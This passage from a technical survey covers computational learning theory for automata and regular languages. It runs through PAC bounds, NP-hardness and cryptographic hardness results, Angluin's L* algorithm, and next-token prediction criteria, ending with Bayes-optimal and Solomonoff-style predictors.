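The initial-segment family has a VC dimension of 1. It shatters {aa}, because L₂ contains aa and L₁ doesn't. It can't shatter any set of two strings, because no language in the family contains the empty string, and every language that contains the longer of two nonempty strings also contains the shorter. Blumer and colleagues proved that some fixed sample size works for every target and distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Their general formula gives a sample size of about 1,284 here, while the direct argument gives 60, so these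 bounds can be far from tight.

The regular languages have an infinite VC dimension. Every finite language is regular, so whatever labels we give to a finite set of strings, the language that contains exactly the strings labelled "yes" agrees with them. This prevents learning because no fixed number of examples is always enough. If the learner gets 1,000 examples, for instance, we can choose 2,000 strings, make them equally likely, and toss a coin to decide whether each one belongs to the target. The learner sees at most half of the strings and can only guess the labels of the others. Its average error is at least 1/4, so it must do badly on some target.

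By the same argument, the family of all finite languages has no fixed PAC sample size, although a learner can identify these languages from text by memorising the examples. The initial-segment family has a PAC sample size of 60 but fails Gold's criterion, so identification in the limit is not simply a stricter version of PAC learning.

We can avoid the problem by letting the sample size grow with the complexity of the target. Blumer and colleagues do this for convex polygons. The class has infinite VC dimension, but it becomes learnable if the sample size may depend on the number of edges. For regular languages, the natural measure of complexity is the number of states in the smallest DFA. The counting bound then gives a sample size that grows only slightly faster than the number of states, so the difficulty of learning automata doesn't come from a shortage of examples.

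### Why it is hard to find a small automaton

The counting bound assumes that the learner can find a machine that agrees with the sample. Testing every ten-state machine, at a billion per second, would take about three million years.

A learner can easily build a DFA that fits the sample by giving every string its own path through a tree of states. But this tree can have almost as many states as the sample has symbols, and it may only memorise the examples. The bound applies only if the learner finds a small machine.

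Gold and Angluin each proved in 1978 that finding the smallest consistent DFA is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would show that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Few theorists believe this. Strictly speaking, Gold's proof was about machines that attach their answers to transitions instead of states, and other researchers adapted it to DFAs in 2024, according to *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026).

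A short proof by Zhang, which Dumitru and colleagues review, turns the problem of colouring a graph into the problem of finding a small DFA. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a colouring must give different colours to any two points that share a line. For a triangle with points x, y and z, let p be the line from x to y, q the line from y to z, and r the line from x to z. The sample treats all six names as symbols:

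- The DFA must accept the empty string, xp, yq and xr.
- It must reject x, y, z, yp, zq and zr.

After reading x or y, the DFA must be in a rejecting state. These two states must differ, because otherwise the symbol p would lead to the same state from each, and the DFA has to accept xp but reject yp. In general, two points joined by a line must lead to different rejecting states, so we can use these states as colours. The triangle needs three colours, so the DFA needs three rejecting states and a fourth state that accepts the empty string.

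Conversely, any colouring with K colours gives a DFA with K + 1 states. An algorithm that always found the smallest DFA would therefore find the smallest number of colours for any graph, which is NP-hard. This proof needs a new symbol for every point and line, but Dumitru and colleagues show that finding the smallest DFA is still NP-hard with two symbols, even when the sample consists of all the prefixes of a single string.

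In 1973, Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin found a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem when the sample contains every string up to some length. But Angluin proved that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of those strings is missing.

A PAC learner doesn't need the smallest DFA consistent with the sample. One that is at most polynomially larger would be enough, because the number of examples could grow to match. But Pitt and Warmuth proved in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent DFA with fewer than sᵏ states, where s is the number of states in the smallest one and k is any fixed power. This holds even if the algorithm can output a regular expression or a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit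 and Nanongkai (2014) later proved in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result much better than the tree that memorises the sample, when the guarantee is measured against the sample's size.

These results limit learners that must output a small automaton or something similar, but a PAC learner may use any classifier it can evaluate quickly. This freedom sometimes makes a hard problem easy. Kearns and Valiant give the example of rules with two alternatives, such as "(u and v) or (w and x)". Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard. But this rule is equivalent to "(u or w) and (u or x) and (v or w) and (v or x)", and a learner that uses the second form can find a good rule in polynomial time.

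Pitt and Warmuth acknowledge that the automata in their own proof are a similar case. These automata accept or reject a string according to how often each symbol occurs, regardless of order, and other researchers had already found an efficient way to predict their answers. So a small automaton can be hard to find even when its answers are easy to predict.

### Why prediction would break encryption

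Valiant suggested in 1984 that cryptography would provide examples of rules that are easy to follow but impossible to learn efficiently. Kearns and Valiant proved this for finite automata, using several encryption schemes, including RSA.

In RSA, the public key consists of two numbers, N and e, where N is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number x, the sender calculates xᵉ and keeps the remainder after division by N. The receiver recovers x by raising the encrypted number to a secret exponent d and again keeping the remainder. For example, let N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. To encrypt 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. To decrypt it, the receiver calculates 31⁷, which is 31 × 31² × 31⁴. The remainders of these three powers are 31, 4 and 16. Their product is 1,984, which leaves a remainder of 4.

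To turn this into a learning problem, Kearns and Valiant make each example from an encrypted number, a list of its repeated squares (31, 4, 16 and so on) and the public key. The label tells the learner whether the original number was odd. Suppose a polynomial-time learner could solve this problem. An eavesdropper who knows only the public key could then break the encryption:

1. She picks numbers at random, encrypts them and labels each one as odd or even. She can make as many examples as she likes, because encryption needs only the public key.
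2. She gives these examples to the learner, which returns a classifier.
3. She intercepts somebody else's message and uses the classifier to predict whether the original number was odd.
4. She recovers the whole number from such predictions. An earlier theorem by Alexi and colleagues shows that this is possible in polynomial time even if the predictions are only slightly better than chance.

The problem shows that automata are hard to learn only if a fairly small automaton can give the right answers. Anyone who knows d can find them by multiplying some of the squares in the list, and a Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this. An automaton can read its input only once, but if each example repeats the input many times in a row, an automaton of polynomial size can evaluate the formula. The secret key is built into this automaton's transitions.

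If RSA is secure, no polynomial-time learner can predict the answers of every DFA even slightly better than a coin toss. Kearns and Valiant prove the same result assuming that certain large numbers are hard to factor. The result holds whether the classifier is an automaton, a neural network or any other efficient program, because the eavesdropper only has to run it.

The theorem depends on unproved assumptions about cryptography, although most secure communication depends on similar ones. It is also a worst-case result about automata that contain secret keys, so it doesn't imply that an automaton with randomly chosen transitions is hard to learn. It describes only how the difficulty grows, so it doesn't give a number of states at which learning becomes impractical.

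### Asking about chosen strings

The eavesdropper can label numbers she encrypted herself. The proof would fail if the learner could choose an encrypted number and ask for its label, because the eavesdropper would have to decrypt that number to answer.

Angluin showed in 1987 that an algorithm called L* can learn DFAs in polynomial time if it can ask a teacher two types of question, which Worrell (2017) explains in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string is in the target language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and asks whether it is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies.

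L* keeps a table whose rows are strings and whose columns are endings. Each entry records whether the row's string followed by the column's ending is in the language. Two strings with different rows must lead to different states of the target automaton, because at least one ending completes one of them to a string in the language but not the other. L* treats strings with equal rows as leading to the same state until it finds evidence that they don't.

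Suppose the target is the language of strings over {a, b} that never contain bb. L* first asks about the empty string, a and b. All three are in the language, so it proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything, and the teacher replies with the counterexample bb. L* adds b and bb to the strings it is studying. So far the empty string and b look alike, since both are in the language. But adding a b to the empty string gives b, which is in the language, while adding a b to b gives bb, which isn't. L* therefore adds b as an ending and fills in the table:

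| String | In the language? | Still in the language with b added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Yes | Start |
| a | Yes | Yes | Start |
| b | Yes | No | After-b |
| ba | Yes | Yes | Start |
| bb | No | No | Trap |
| bba | No | No | Trap |
| bbb | No | No | Trap |

The table has three different rows, so the automaton needs at least three states. The table also gives the transitions. For example, b leads to After-b, and ba has the same row as the empty string, so reading an a in After-b leads back to Start. After querying only eleven strings, L* proposes the three-state automaton described at the beginning of the report, and the teacher confirms it.

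*Learning Automata* (2024) describes two checks that L* makes before each proposal. If adding a symbol to a main string produces a row that no main string has, L* has found a new state and adds the longer string to the main strings. If two strings have equal rows but adding the same symbol to both makes their rows differ, L* adds an ending that separates them. If the smallest DFA for the target has n states, there can be at most n different rows. Every counterexample leads to at least one new row, so L* makes at most n proposals. The number of membership queries is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

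In practice, a teacher may be able to classify strings but not to check a whole automaton. The learner can then test each proposal on random labelled examples and use any mistake as a counterexample. If the target has ten states, the learner makes at most ten proposals. If it tests each on 106 examples, it has at most a 5% chance of accepting a proposal with an error above 5%. It therefore needs at most 1,060 random examples, similar to the 1,120 from the counting bound, but it can also find an automaton quickly.

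Membership queries don't make every similar family learnable. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under cryptographic assumptions like those above, these queries are not enough to learn languages defined by combining several DFAs, for example by accepting a string only if all of them accept it. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* that even single DFAs remain hard to learn from random strings with more detailed labels, which show the symbols that can come next at every point in a valid string.

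### When every example is positive

PAC learning does not fit well with data that contain only valid strings, such as sentences people have written. Clark and Thollard point out in *Partially Distribution-Free Learning of Regular Languages from Positive Samples* that a learner accepting every string makes no errors on such data. For the initial-segment family, a learner could make no errors by always answering L∞, without looking at the examples.

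Valiant's original definition avoids this by not allowing the classifier to accept any string outside the target language. The learner that accepts strings up to the longest example meets this requirement, and 60 positive examples are enough for it. But the requirement is too strict for the regular languages as a whole. Whatever examples the learner has seen, the target may be the finite language containing exactly those strings, so the learner can never safely accept another string and can only memorise its examples.

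Clark and Thollard keep Valiant's rule but restrict the distributions. They assume that a probabilistic automaton generates the examples, that it can generate exactly the strings of the target language, and that its current state and next symbol determine its next state. Their algorithm starts with one state and collects the endings that follow each state in the sample. When a new transition occurs often enough, the algorithm compares the endings that follow it with those of the existing states. If they are similar to those of an existing state, the algorithm connects the transition to that state. Otherwise it creates a new one. The algorithm leaves out rare transitions, so the resulting automaton usually rejects a small part of the language but, with high probability, accepts no strings outside it.

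They prove that the number of examples needed is polynomial, but it also depends on how different the states are. For any two states, the probability of some ending must differ by more than a number μ. In the original two-state automaton for strings without bb, the ending b has probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 from Start and 0 from After-b. No other ending has a larger difference, so μ is about 1/16. For ε = δ = 0.05, their formula requires about 25 million strings. The algorithm might work with far fewer, but a polynomial guarantee is not always practical.

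Another proposal, by François Denis, is to draw all examples from one distribution that favours strings with short descriptions. Clark and Thollard object that no program can sample from this distribution and that real data are unlikely to follow it. They prefer a distribution that depends on the language, since the people who produce sentences already speak the language.

If the aim is to predict how often strings occur, one proposal is to learn their distribution. But under the most common measure of error for this task, a successful learner must give every string a positive probability, so the learned distribution no longer separates valid strings from invalid ones.

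## What changes when the learner predicts the next token?

After each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, rather than naming a language or sorting strings into valid and invalid ones. It has to do this after seeing a limited amount of text. The criterion of Akyürek and colleagues suits this task because it requires an approximately correct next-token distribution from a finite set of samples.

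After ab, the two-state automaton for strings without bb writes a with probability 3/4 and stops with probability 1/4. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to a, 0.25 to stopping and 0.05 to b. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.05, so the model's prediction of the next token is nearly right. The model would still be wrong if the task were to name the language, because it allows the string abb.

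Under this criterion, as in PAC learning, the learner has to give an approximate answer from finitely many examples. But a next-token predictor gets no labels, and it has to learn the distribution the examples come from. In PAC learning, that distribution only supplies the examples and determines how much each error counts. Akyürek and colleagues also average over a fixed prior, and they set no ε or δ for a model to reach and no limit on its running time.

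Predicting probabilities also discourages a learner from accepting too many strings, which positive examples alone can't do for a classifier. A predictor's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability it gives to illegal tokens leaves less for the legal ones. Suppose the target is L₃ but the model predicts as if the target were L∞, with an even chance of another a after each one. After aaa, the model gives the end of the string a probability of only 1/2, although the string is certain to end there.

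### From token errors to string errors

A model that predicts each next token also defines a distribution over whole strings. The probability it gives a string is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, including the end-of-string token. We can therefore ask how errors in the next-token distributions affect the distribution over strings.

The usual measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q is the model's, the divergence D(P‖Q) is the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over strings x drawn from P. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) explains it in terms of data compression. If we compress strings from P with a code designed for Q, the divergence is the average number of extra bits per string.

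Both P(x) and Q(x) are products with one factor for each token, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term for each token. We can average each term separately. Among the strings that begin with some prefix w, the average of the term for the next token is just the divergence between the two next-token distributions after w. This gives the chain rule:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all prefixes w of (probability that a string begins with w) × (divergence between the next-token distributions after w).

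For automata, we can group together the prefixes that lead to the same state. Suppose a model has the right two states for strings without bb, but in Start it gives a and b a probability of 3/8 each, instead of 1/2 and 1/4. The divergence in Start is

1/2 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.061 bits.

The automaton is in Start 3.2 times per string on average, so the divergence between the two distributions over strings is 3.2 × 0.061, or about 0.2 bits.

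The chain rule also explains why training on next tokens teaches a model the distribution over strings. Akyürek and colleagues train their models to maximize the probability of the tokens that occur. The average negative log probability a model assigns to a string, in bits, is the entropy of the source, which no model can reduce, plus the divergence. Lowering this average therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount.

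Small errors add up when a model generates text. If 1% of its probability goes to illegal tokens at every step, a string of 50 tokens is entirely legal with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about one in 23,000. To keep 95% of 50-token strings legal, the error would have to fall to about 0.1% per step. A next-token test doesn't show this accumulation, because the model predicts each token from a correct prefix rather than from its own earlier output.

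Very different languages can have almost the same next-token distributions. Suppose one automaton writes an a and then, after each a, stops or writes another with equal probability. It generates L∞, and the string of j a's has probability 2⁻ʲ. A second automaton does the same but always stops after the thirtieth a, so it generates L₃₀. Their predictions differ only after exactly 30 a's, and only about one string in 537 million gets that far. The total variation distance between their distributions over strings is 2⁻³⁰, less than one in a billion.

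A learner that settles on L₃₀ when the target is L∞ fails Gold's criterion, but its predictions are almost perfect. Under the next-token criterion, the difference between a very long finite language and an infinite one is negligible, so the difficulty that makes the initial-segment family unlearnable from text disappears. Ignoring that difference is reasonable for prediction, but not if the question is whether the learner has understood that the language is infinite.

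KL divergence is stricter than total variation distance in this example. If the target is L∞ and the model is the second automaton, the divergence is infinite because the model gives zero probability to strings that can occur. If the model instead gives a probability of one in a million to the thirty-first a and then continues like the first automaton, the divergence falls to less than 0.00000002 bits. Adding small probabilities like this is a form of smoothing, and algorithms that have to achieve a low KL divergence depend on it.

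### How hard it is to learn a distribution

Kearns and colleagues adapted PAC learning to distributions. The learner sees independent draws from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output, in polynomial time, a hypothesis whose divergence from that distribution is at most ε. The hypothesis can be an evaluator, which computes the probability of any string, or a generator, which produces random strings with approximately the right frequencies.

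A learner that can generate strings efficiently may not be able to compute their probabilities efficiently. In one of their examples, each output bit of a circuit is the OR of a few random input bits, and several outputs can share an input. An efficient learner can reconstruct this circuit exactly and use it to generate strings. But computing the probability of a particular output string is as hard as counting all the solutions of certain logical formulas, which is probably impossible in polynomial time. A next-token predictor can do both, since it can multiply its predicted probabilities to evaluate a string and sample from them to generate one.

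Kearns and colleagues found that some probabilistic automata are hard to learn with an evaluator, and therefore with a next-token predictor. One such automaton generates strings of 50 bits. The first 49 are fair coin tosses. The automaton sets the last bit to 1 if a secret subset of those 49 positions contains an odd number of 1s and to 0 if the number is even, then flips that bit with probability 10%.

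About 100 states are enough for the automaton. They form two rows, one for an even number of 1s in the secret positions so far and one for an odd number. A 1 in a secret position moves the automaton to the other row, and any other bit leaves it in the same row.

To predict the last bit, a learner has to find the secret set, or something equivalent to it. Without the 10% noise, each string would give an equation about the secret positions, and the learner could solve them by Gaussian elimination. With noise, nobody knows a polynomial-time method. If none exists, no efficient learner can learn an evaluator for every probabilistic automaton of polynomial size.

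A model can get a good average score despite this theorem. Suppose it ignores the secret set and always gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities. Its predictions are exactly right at the first 49 positions. At the last position, the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the total variation distance is 0.4. Averaged over all 50 positions, the distance is only 0.008, which is smaller than most practical tests could require, even though the model has learned nothing about the rule that makes the distribution difficult.

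The difficulty also disappears if the learner can choose the prefixes. For the 50-bit automaton, it can ask for the probability that the last bit is 1 after a string of 49 bits with a single 1. The answer is 90% if that 1 is in a secret position and 10% otherwise, so 49 queries reveal all the secret positions. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses such queries to learn a broad class of models. It arranges a model's log-probabilities in a table, with past texts as rows and possible continuations as columns, and assumes that a low-rank table approximates it well. Combinations of a few basic patterns can then reproduce nearly the whole table. Earlier experiments found this property in real language models. Models with this property can still contain noisy parities, so they can be hard to learn from samples, but the paper gives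 an efficient algorithm that learns them from queries.

### Conditions that make automata learnable

Learners that have only samples need some other restriction. Ron, Singer and Tishby proved in *On the Learnability and Usage of Acyclic Probabilistic Finite Automata* that an efficient algorithm can learn automata that never return to an earlier state, as long as their states are sufficiently distinguishable. As in Clark and Thollard's result on regular languages, a number μ measures how different the states are, and the learner may use more time and examples when μ is small.

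The 50-bit automaton shows why this condition helps. After the first secret position, the automaton can be in either of two states, depending on whether it has just written a 1. From both states, it still has to write many random bits, so every particular ending is extremely unlikely. If the first position is secret, the probability of any ending differs between the two states by at most about 3 in 10¹⁵. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/μ may then take extremely long, so the result of Ron and colleagues doesn't contradict the hardness theorem.

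In *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Clark and Thollard (2004) extended the result to automata with loops, which can generate strings of any length. Their algorithm resembles the one they used for learning regular languages from positive examples, but it sends all rare transitions to one extra state instead of leaving them out. It also gives every token at least a small probability, so no string has probability zero.

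If the automaton has loops, the expected number of further symbols must also be below some limit L from every state, including rare ones. Suppose an automaton enters a certain state in only one string in 1,000, but then writes a million more symbols on average before it stops. A learner with 500 strings will probably have none that reach this state. Yet the automaton spends an average of 1,000 steps per string in it, so by the chain rule an error of 0.01 bits at each of these steps adds 10 bits to the divergence.

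With total variation distance, the same mistake adds at most 0.001 to the distance, because it affects only one string in 1,000. Clark and Thollard conjectured that a learner judged by this distance would need no limit on length. *PAC-Learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata in Terms of Variation Distance* later confirmed that switching to this distance allows a simpler algorithm and a stronger result.

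These guarantees can require enormous samples even for easy automata. For the two-state automaton without bb, with ε = δ = 0.05, Clark and Thollard's formula gives more than 10²³ strings. A learner that already knew the two states and had to estimate only the probabilities would need about a hundred. The formula covers every automaton with the same number of states, distinguishability and expected length, and the proof is not optimized to give the smallest sufficient sample.

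### Predicting well with a short memory

A model can predict well on average without finding the automaton's states. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) that, for many sources, a model can do this using only the most recent symbols.

Suppose a source has 12 hidden states and writes symbols without end. The past helps us predict the future only through what it reveals about the current state. Specifying one of 12 states takes at most log₂ 12 bits, or about 3.58, so the past contains at most that much information about the future. Suppose one predictor knows the automaton and sees the entire past, while another sees only the last ℓ symbols but knows the true probability of each next symbol after every possible window of that length. By the theorem, the average divergence between their predictions is at most 3.58/ℓ bits, so a window of 36 symbols is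 enough to keep it within 0.1 bits.

The proof uses a third predictor, which is even more forgetful:

1. We divide the sequence into blocks of ℓ symbols. The third predictor forgets everything at the start of each block and then remembers only the symbols in the current block.
2. By the chain rule, its total excess error over a block is the amount of information that the forgotten past contains about the symbols in the block. This is at most 3.58 bits.
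3. The predictor with the sliding window always sees the last ℓ symbols, so it sees everything the third predictor does and usually more. Its average error can't be larger.
4. Its total excess error over ℓ symbols is therefore at most 3.58 bits, and its average is at most 3.58/ℓ.

Intuitively, whenever the short-memory predictor does badly, the unexpected next symbol gives it information about the hidden state. There are only 3.58 bits of that information to gain, so the predictor can't keep doing badly for long.

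An average excess of 0.1 bits is not negligible, because it allows an average total variation distance of up to about 0.19. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.06, we would need an excess of about 0.01 bits and a window of 359 symbols. But these are limits for the worst source with 12 states, and many sources need a much shorter window. For strings without bb, one symbol is enough, because the automaton is in After-b exactly when the last symbol was b.

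A short window can also be enough to predict a source with very long patterns. Sharan and colleagues give the example of an automaton that repeats a fixed sequence of bits forever. Suppose the sequence has 1,000 bits and looks random. A window of 20 bits then almost always occurs at only one point in the sequence, so a predictor that has learned it can use those 20 bits to find its place and continue correctly.

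The theorem limits how much memory a predictor needs while predicting, but the predictor must first learn the probabilities for each window. With two symbols, there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible windows of length 36. Far fewer may actually occur, but in the worst case the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the window.

A learner with unlimited computing power could succeed with far less data, because a 12-state automaton has relatively few probabilities to estimate. Sharan and colleagues show that efficient learners can't always do the same. For large alphabets their proof assumes that certain logical puzzles are hard, and for small ones it uses noisy parity again. Some sources are easier to learn because they need a long memory only in certain contexts. *The Power of Amnesia* (Ron, Singer and Tishby, 1996) gives an algorithm for automata of this kind.

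A learner can also use the older symbols instead of discarding them. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) describes a method that averages over the possible sequences of hidden states. The paper also determines how small the error can be for the hardest source of a given size.

Sharan and colleagues consider their theorem good news for applications such as character recognition, where average accuracy is what matters, because simple methods work there. For applications that depend on distant parts of a text, they consider it a reason to distrust average error as a measure. A predictor can ignore every long-range connection and still score well if there are not too many of them. The 50-bit automaton is an extreme case, because all its long-range structure affects a single bit.

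They suggest testing predictions only at selected positions, or giving more weight to less common tokens. Testing selected positions would expose the model that guesses the last of the 50 bits, but weighting less common tokens would not, because 0 and 1 are equally common. A useful test of long-range structure therefore requires identifying the positions where that structure matters, which is easy for an artificial language but much harder for English.

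### Labels for every legal next symbol

A sample from a language shows which symbol came next, but not which others could have come next. Suppose the learner received this information as well. For every prefix of a valid string, it would learn which symbols can still lead to a valid string and whether the prefix is already valid by itself. For the string ab in the language without bb, the labels would be:

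| Prefix | Can a come next? | Can b come next? | Already a valid string? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ab | Yes | No | Yes |

Researchers have often used such labels to test neural networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that a language model can also provide them. Many systems generate text by discarding unlikely tokens at each step and sampling from the rest. The remaining tokens are the legal ones, and the model can stop where the end-of-text token is among them. A method that learned efficiently from these labels could therefore work out which texts such a system can produce.

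Bhattamishra and colleagues count a prediction for a string as correct only if every label at every prefix is right. The other requirements are those of PAC learning, except that every example is a valid string.

The additional labels can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. For example, a language might contain every ten-bit string whose second bit is 1 and whose fourth bit is 0. A rule like this, which fixes some bits and ignores the rest, is called a conjunction. With only yes/no labels, a learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the strings. With the additional labels, a single valid string is enough, because its labels show that only a 1 can come second, only a 0 can come fourth, and either bit can appear in any other position.

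In a 2023 workshop paper, the same three researchers argued that learning from these labels was possible in polynomial time. They later discovered that this was wrong. In their 2025 paper, they withdraw the claim and prove that, under the usual cryptographic assumptions, DFAs cannot be learned from these labels in polynomial time.

The proof starts with a DFA that accepts only strings of some fixed length N. Kearns and Valiant's theorem, which connects learning with breaking encryption, already applies to such automata. The proof then changes the language so that nearly all the new labels become predictable. Every valid string in the new language has N + 1 bits. A string of this length is always valid if its last bit is 1, but if its last bit is 0, it is valid only if the original DFA accepts the first N bits.

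Bhattamishra and colleagues construct a DFA for the new language as follows:

1. They keep the original states, each of which the DFA can reach only after a certain number of symbols. The only exception is the trap state.
2. They add a chain of N states that only counts symbols. Whenever the original DFA would enter the trap state before the end, the new one enters this chain at the appropriate point.
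3. After N symbols, a 1 leads to an accepting state from everywhere. A 0 leads there only from the original accepting states, and otherwise leads to the trap state.

This adds at most N + 1 states. As an example, suppose the original DFA accepts three-bit strings with an odd number of 1s. It rejects 101, so in the new language 1011 is valid but 1010 is not. The labels for 1011 are:

| Prefix | Can 0 come next? | Can 1 come next? | Already a valid string? |
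|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 101 | No | Yes | No |
| 1011 | No | No | Yes |

Before the third symbol, both bits are always possible, because the string can still end with a 1. The only label that depends on the original DFA is whether 0 can follow 101, and it equals the original yes/no label for 101.

An efficient and accurate learner for the new problem would therefore give us an efficient way to learn the original DFAs, and so to break the encryption. We take ordinary labelled strings, add a 1 to each and fill in the labels, which we can do without knowing the DFA. We then train the learner on these examples. To classify a new string of length N, we check whether its predictor allows 0 as the next symbol.

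Like Kearns and Valiant's theorem, the result applies to every efficient predictor, including neural networks. It also holds if the learner gets invalid strings with the same detailed labels. But it depends on the strict measure of error. For N = 50, every example has 156 labels, and a learner that knows how the language is constructed can predict 155 of them, more than 99%, without looking at the data or knowing anything about the original DFA.

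The examples in the proof are also unusual because they all end in 1, so only the labels show when a 0 would be legal. If the strings came from a probabilistic automaton that sometimes used every legal symbol, some would end in 0 and give the learner more evidence of when 0 is legal. The noisy parity theorem covers this case, because there the automaton itself generates the examples.

Both results concern automata designed to be hard to learn. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) notes that nobody has proved a similar hardness result for PAC learning DFAs whose transitions and accepting states are chosen at random. Akyürek and colleagues also use random automata, but they choose them differently.

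## Why judge a learner on average over a fixed prior of languages?

PAC learning requires success on every automaton in the family, even one built around an encryption key. Akyürek and colleagues instead average over a fixed prior, and they note that natural language modelling has one too. A language model learns from a large collection of text. Most of the text it later has to continue comes from much the same mixture of languages, subjects and styles, and ordinary users don't search for the language on which it will do worst.

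A trained model also has an advantage over a PAC learner because it trains on many languages from the prior and can learn which kinds are common before it is given a new one.

If π(L) is the prior probability of language L, the two requirements are:

- **PAC learning:** for every L in the family and every distribution of examples, Pr(error on L ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.
- **Average over a prior:** the sum over all L of π(L) × (expected next-token error on L) is small.

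The second line replaces "for every L" in the first with a weighted sum over languages. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely languages, and a learner predicts 1,023 of them perfectly but gets every prediction for the last one completely wrong. It fails the first requirement, but its average total variation distance is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so it meets the second unless the allowed error is very small.

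### The best predictor for a known prior

If we know the prior, we can write down the best possible predictor. It gives each next token the probability

sum over all L of p(L | text so far) × p(next token | text so far, L),

where p(L | text so far) is proportional to π(L) × p(text so far | L). In other words, it weights each language by its prior and its fit to the text, then averages the languages' predictions. This is the Bayes-optimal predictor.

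In a simple example, the prior has only two languages, L₃ and L∞, each with probability 1/2. In both, an automaton writes an a, then stops or continues with equal probability after each a, except that in L₃ it always stops after the third. The first two strings are a and aaa. The string a is equally likely in both languages, but aaa has probability 1/4 in L₃ and 1/8 in L∞, so L₃ is now twice as likely as L∞. If the third string also begins with aaa, the predictor's probability that it ends there is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If a fourth a appears instead, the probability of L₃ drops to zero, and from then on the predictor's probabilities are the same as those of L∞.

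We can limit how much the predictor loses by not knowing the language in advance. Its log loss on a text is the sum of log₂(1/q) over the tokens, where q is the probability it gave to the token that occurred. The bound takes three steps:

1. If we multiply the predictor's next-token probabilities together, we get its probability for the whole text. This equals the sum over all L of π(L) × p(text | L).
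2. Every term in that sum is positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true language. If the true language has prior probability p, the predictor gives the text at least p times its true probability.
3. Taking logarithms, the predictor's log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by at most log₂(1/p) bits.

The limit applies to the whole text, however long it is. In the example p is 1/2, so the limit is one bit. If the target is L∞, the predictor loses log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, on the fourth a, while the true distribution loses only one. But before that the predictor had lost 0.58 bits less than the true distribution, because the sample happened to look like L₃. Its total excess is therefore exactly one bit and never grows after that.

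With 1,024 equally likely languages, the limit is 10 bits. Problems in the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues average 382 tokens, so this is 0.026 bits per token, which keeps the average total variation distance just below 0.1. There are at most 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰ ten-state automata with two symbols. If all are equally likely and each has one fixed distribution, the limit is about 76 bits, or 0.2 bits per token.

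No predictor has a lower average log loss over the prior than the Bayes-optimal predictor. If M is the distribution over texts that the Bayes-optimal predictor defines, the average log loss of any other predictor Q is D(M‖Q) bits higher.

A predictor can predict well without identifying which language the strings come from. If L₃₀ replaced L₃, the predictor would almost certainly still assign each language probability exactly 1/2 after 1,000 strings, because the two next-token distributions differ only after thirty a's.

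### A prior over all computer programs

A learner that doesn't know the prior could use one that covers every computable source. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior, and *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) applies it to children's language learning.

We can define the probability of a text as the chance that a computer program made of random bits prints it. A particular program of l bits turns up with probability 2⁻ˡ, so texts with short programs are far more probable than texts that need long ones.

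This prior favours simple explanations, and we can also express that preference as a code length. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* explains that an efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for something with probability p, so a grammar that takes 50 bits to describe has a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the learner's input, with random coin tosses for the unpredictable parts. That program acts as a language with prior probability 2⁻ᴷ, so the total excess loss is at most K bits. Solomonoff's theorem gives a corresponding limit on squared error. If the text consists of bits, the expected squared errors in the predicted probability of the next bit add up to at most (ln 2)/2 × K, or about 0.35K, over an endless text. For a program of 1,000 bits, the predictions can therefore be wrong by more than 0.1 at no more than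 about 35,000 places on average.

Hsu and colleagues use this to explain how a child could learn restrictions without being corrected. English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A grammar that allows the contraction everywhere is shorter, but it gives probability to sentences that nobody says. Suppose the restriction takes 50 bits to describe, and the looser grammar gives the contraction a 10% chance wherever the contraction is wrong. Each time a speaker uses the full form there, the stricter grammar encodes the sentence in log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, fewer bits. After about 330 such sentences, the stricter grammar becomes the better explanation.

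They also report a general bound on such mistakes. Over an endless text, the expected total probability that the learner gives to ungrammatical next words is at most about 1.44K. The bound holds for any computable source, even if the sentences aren't independent, as they had to be for exact identification from random draws.

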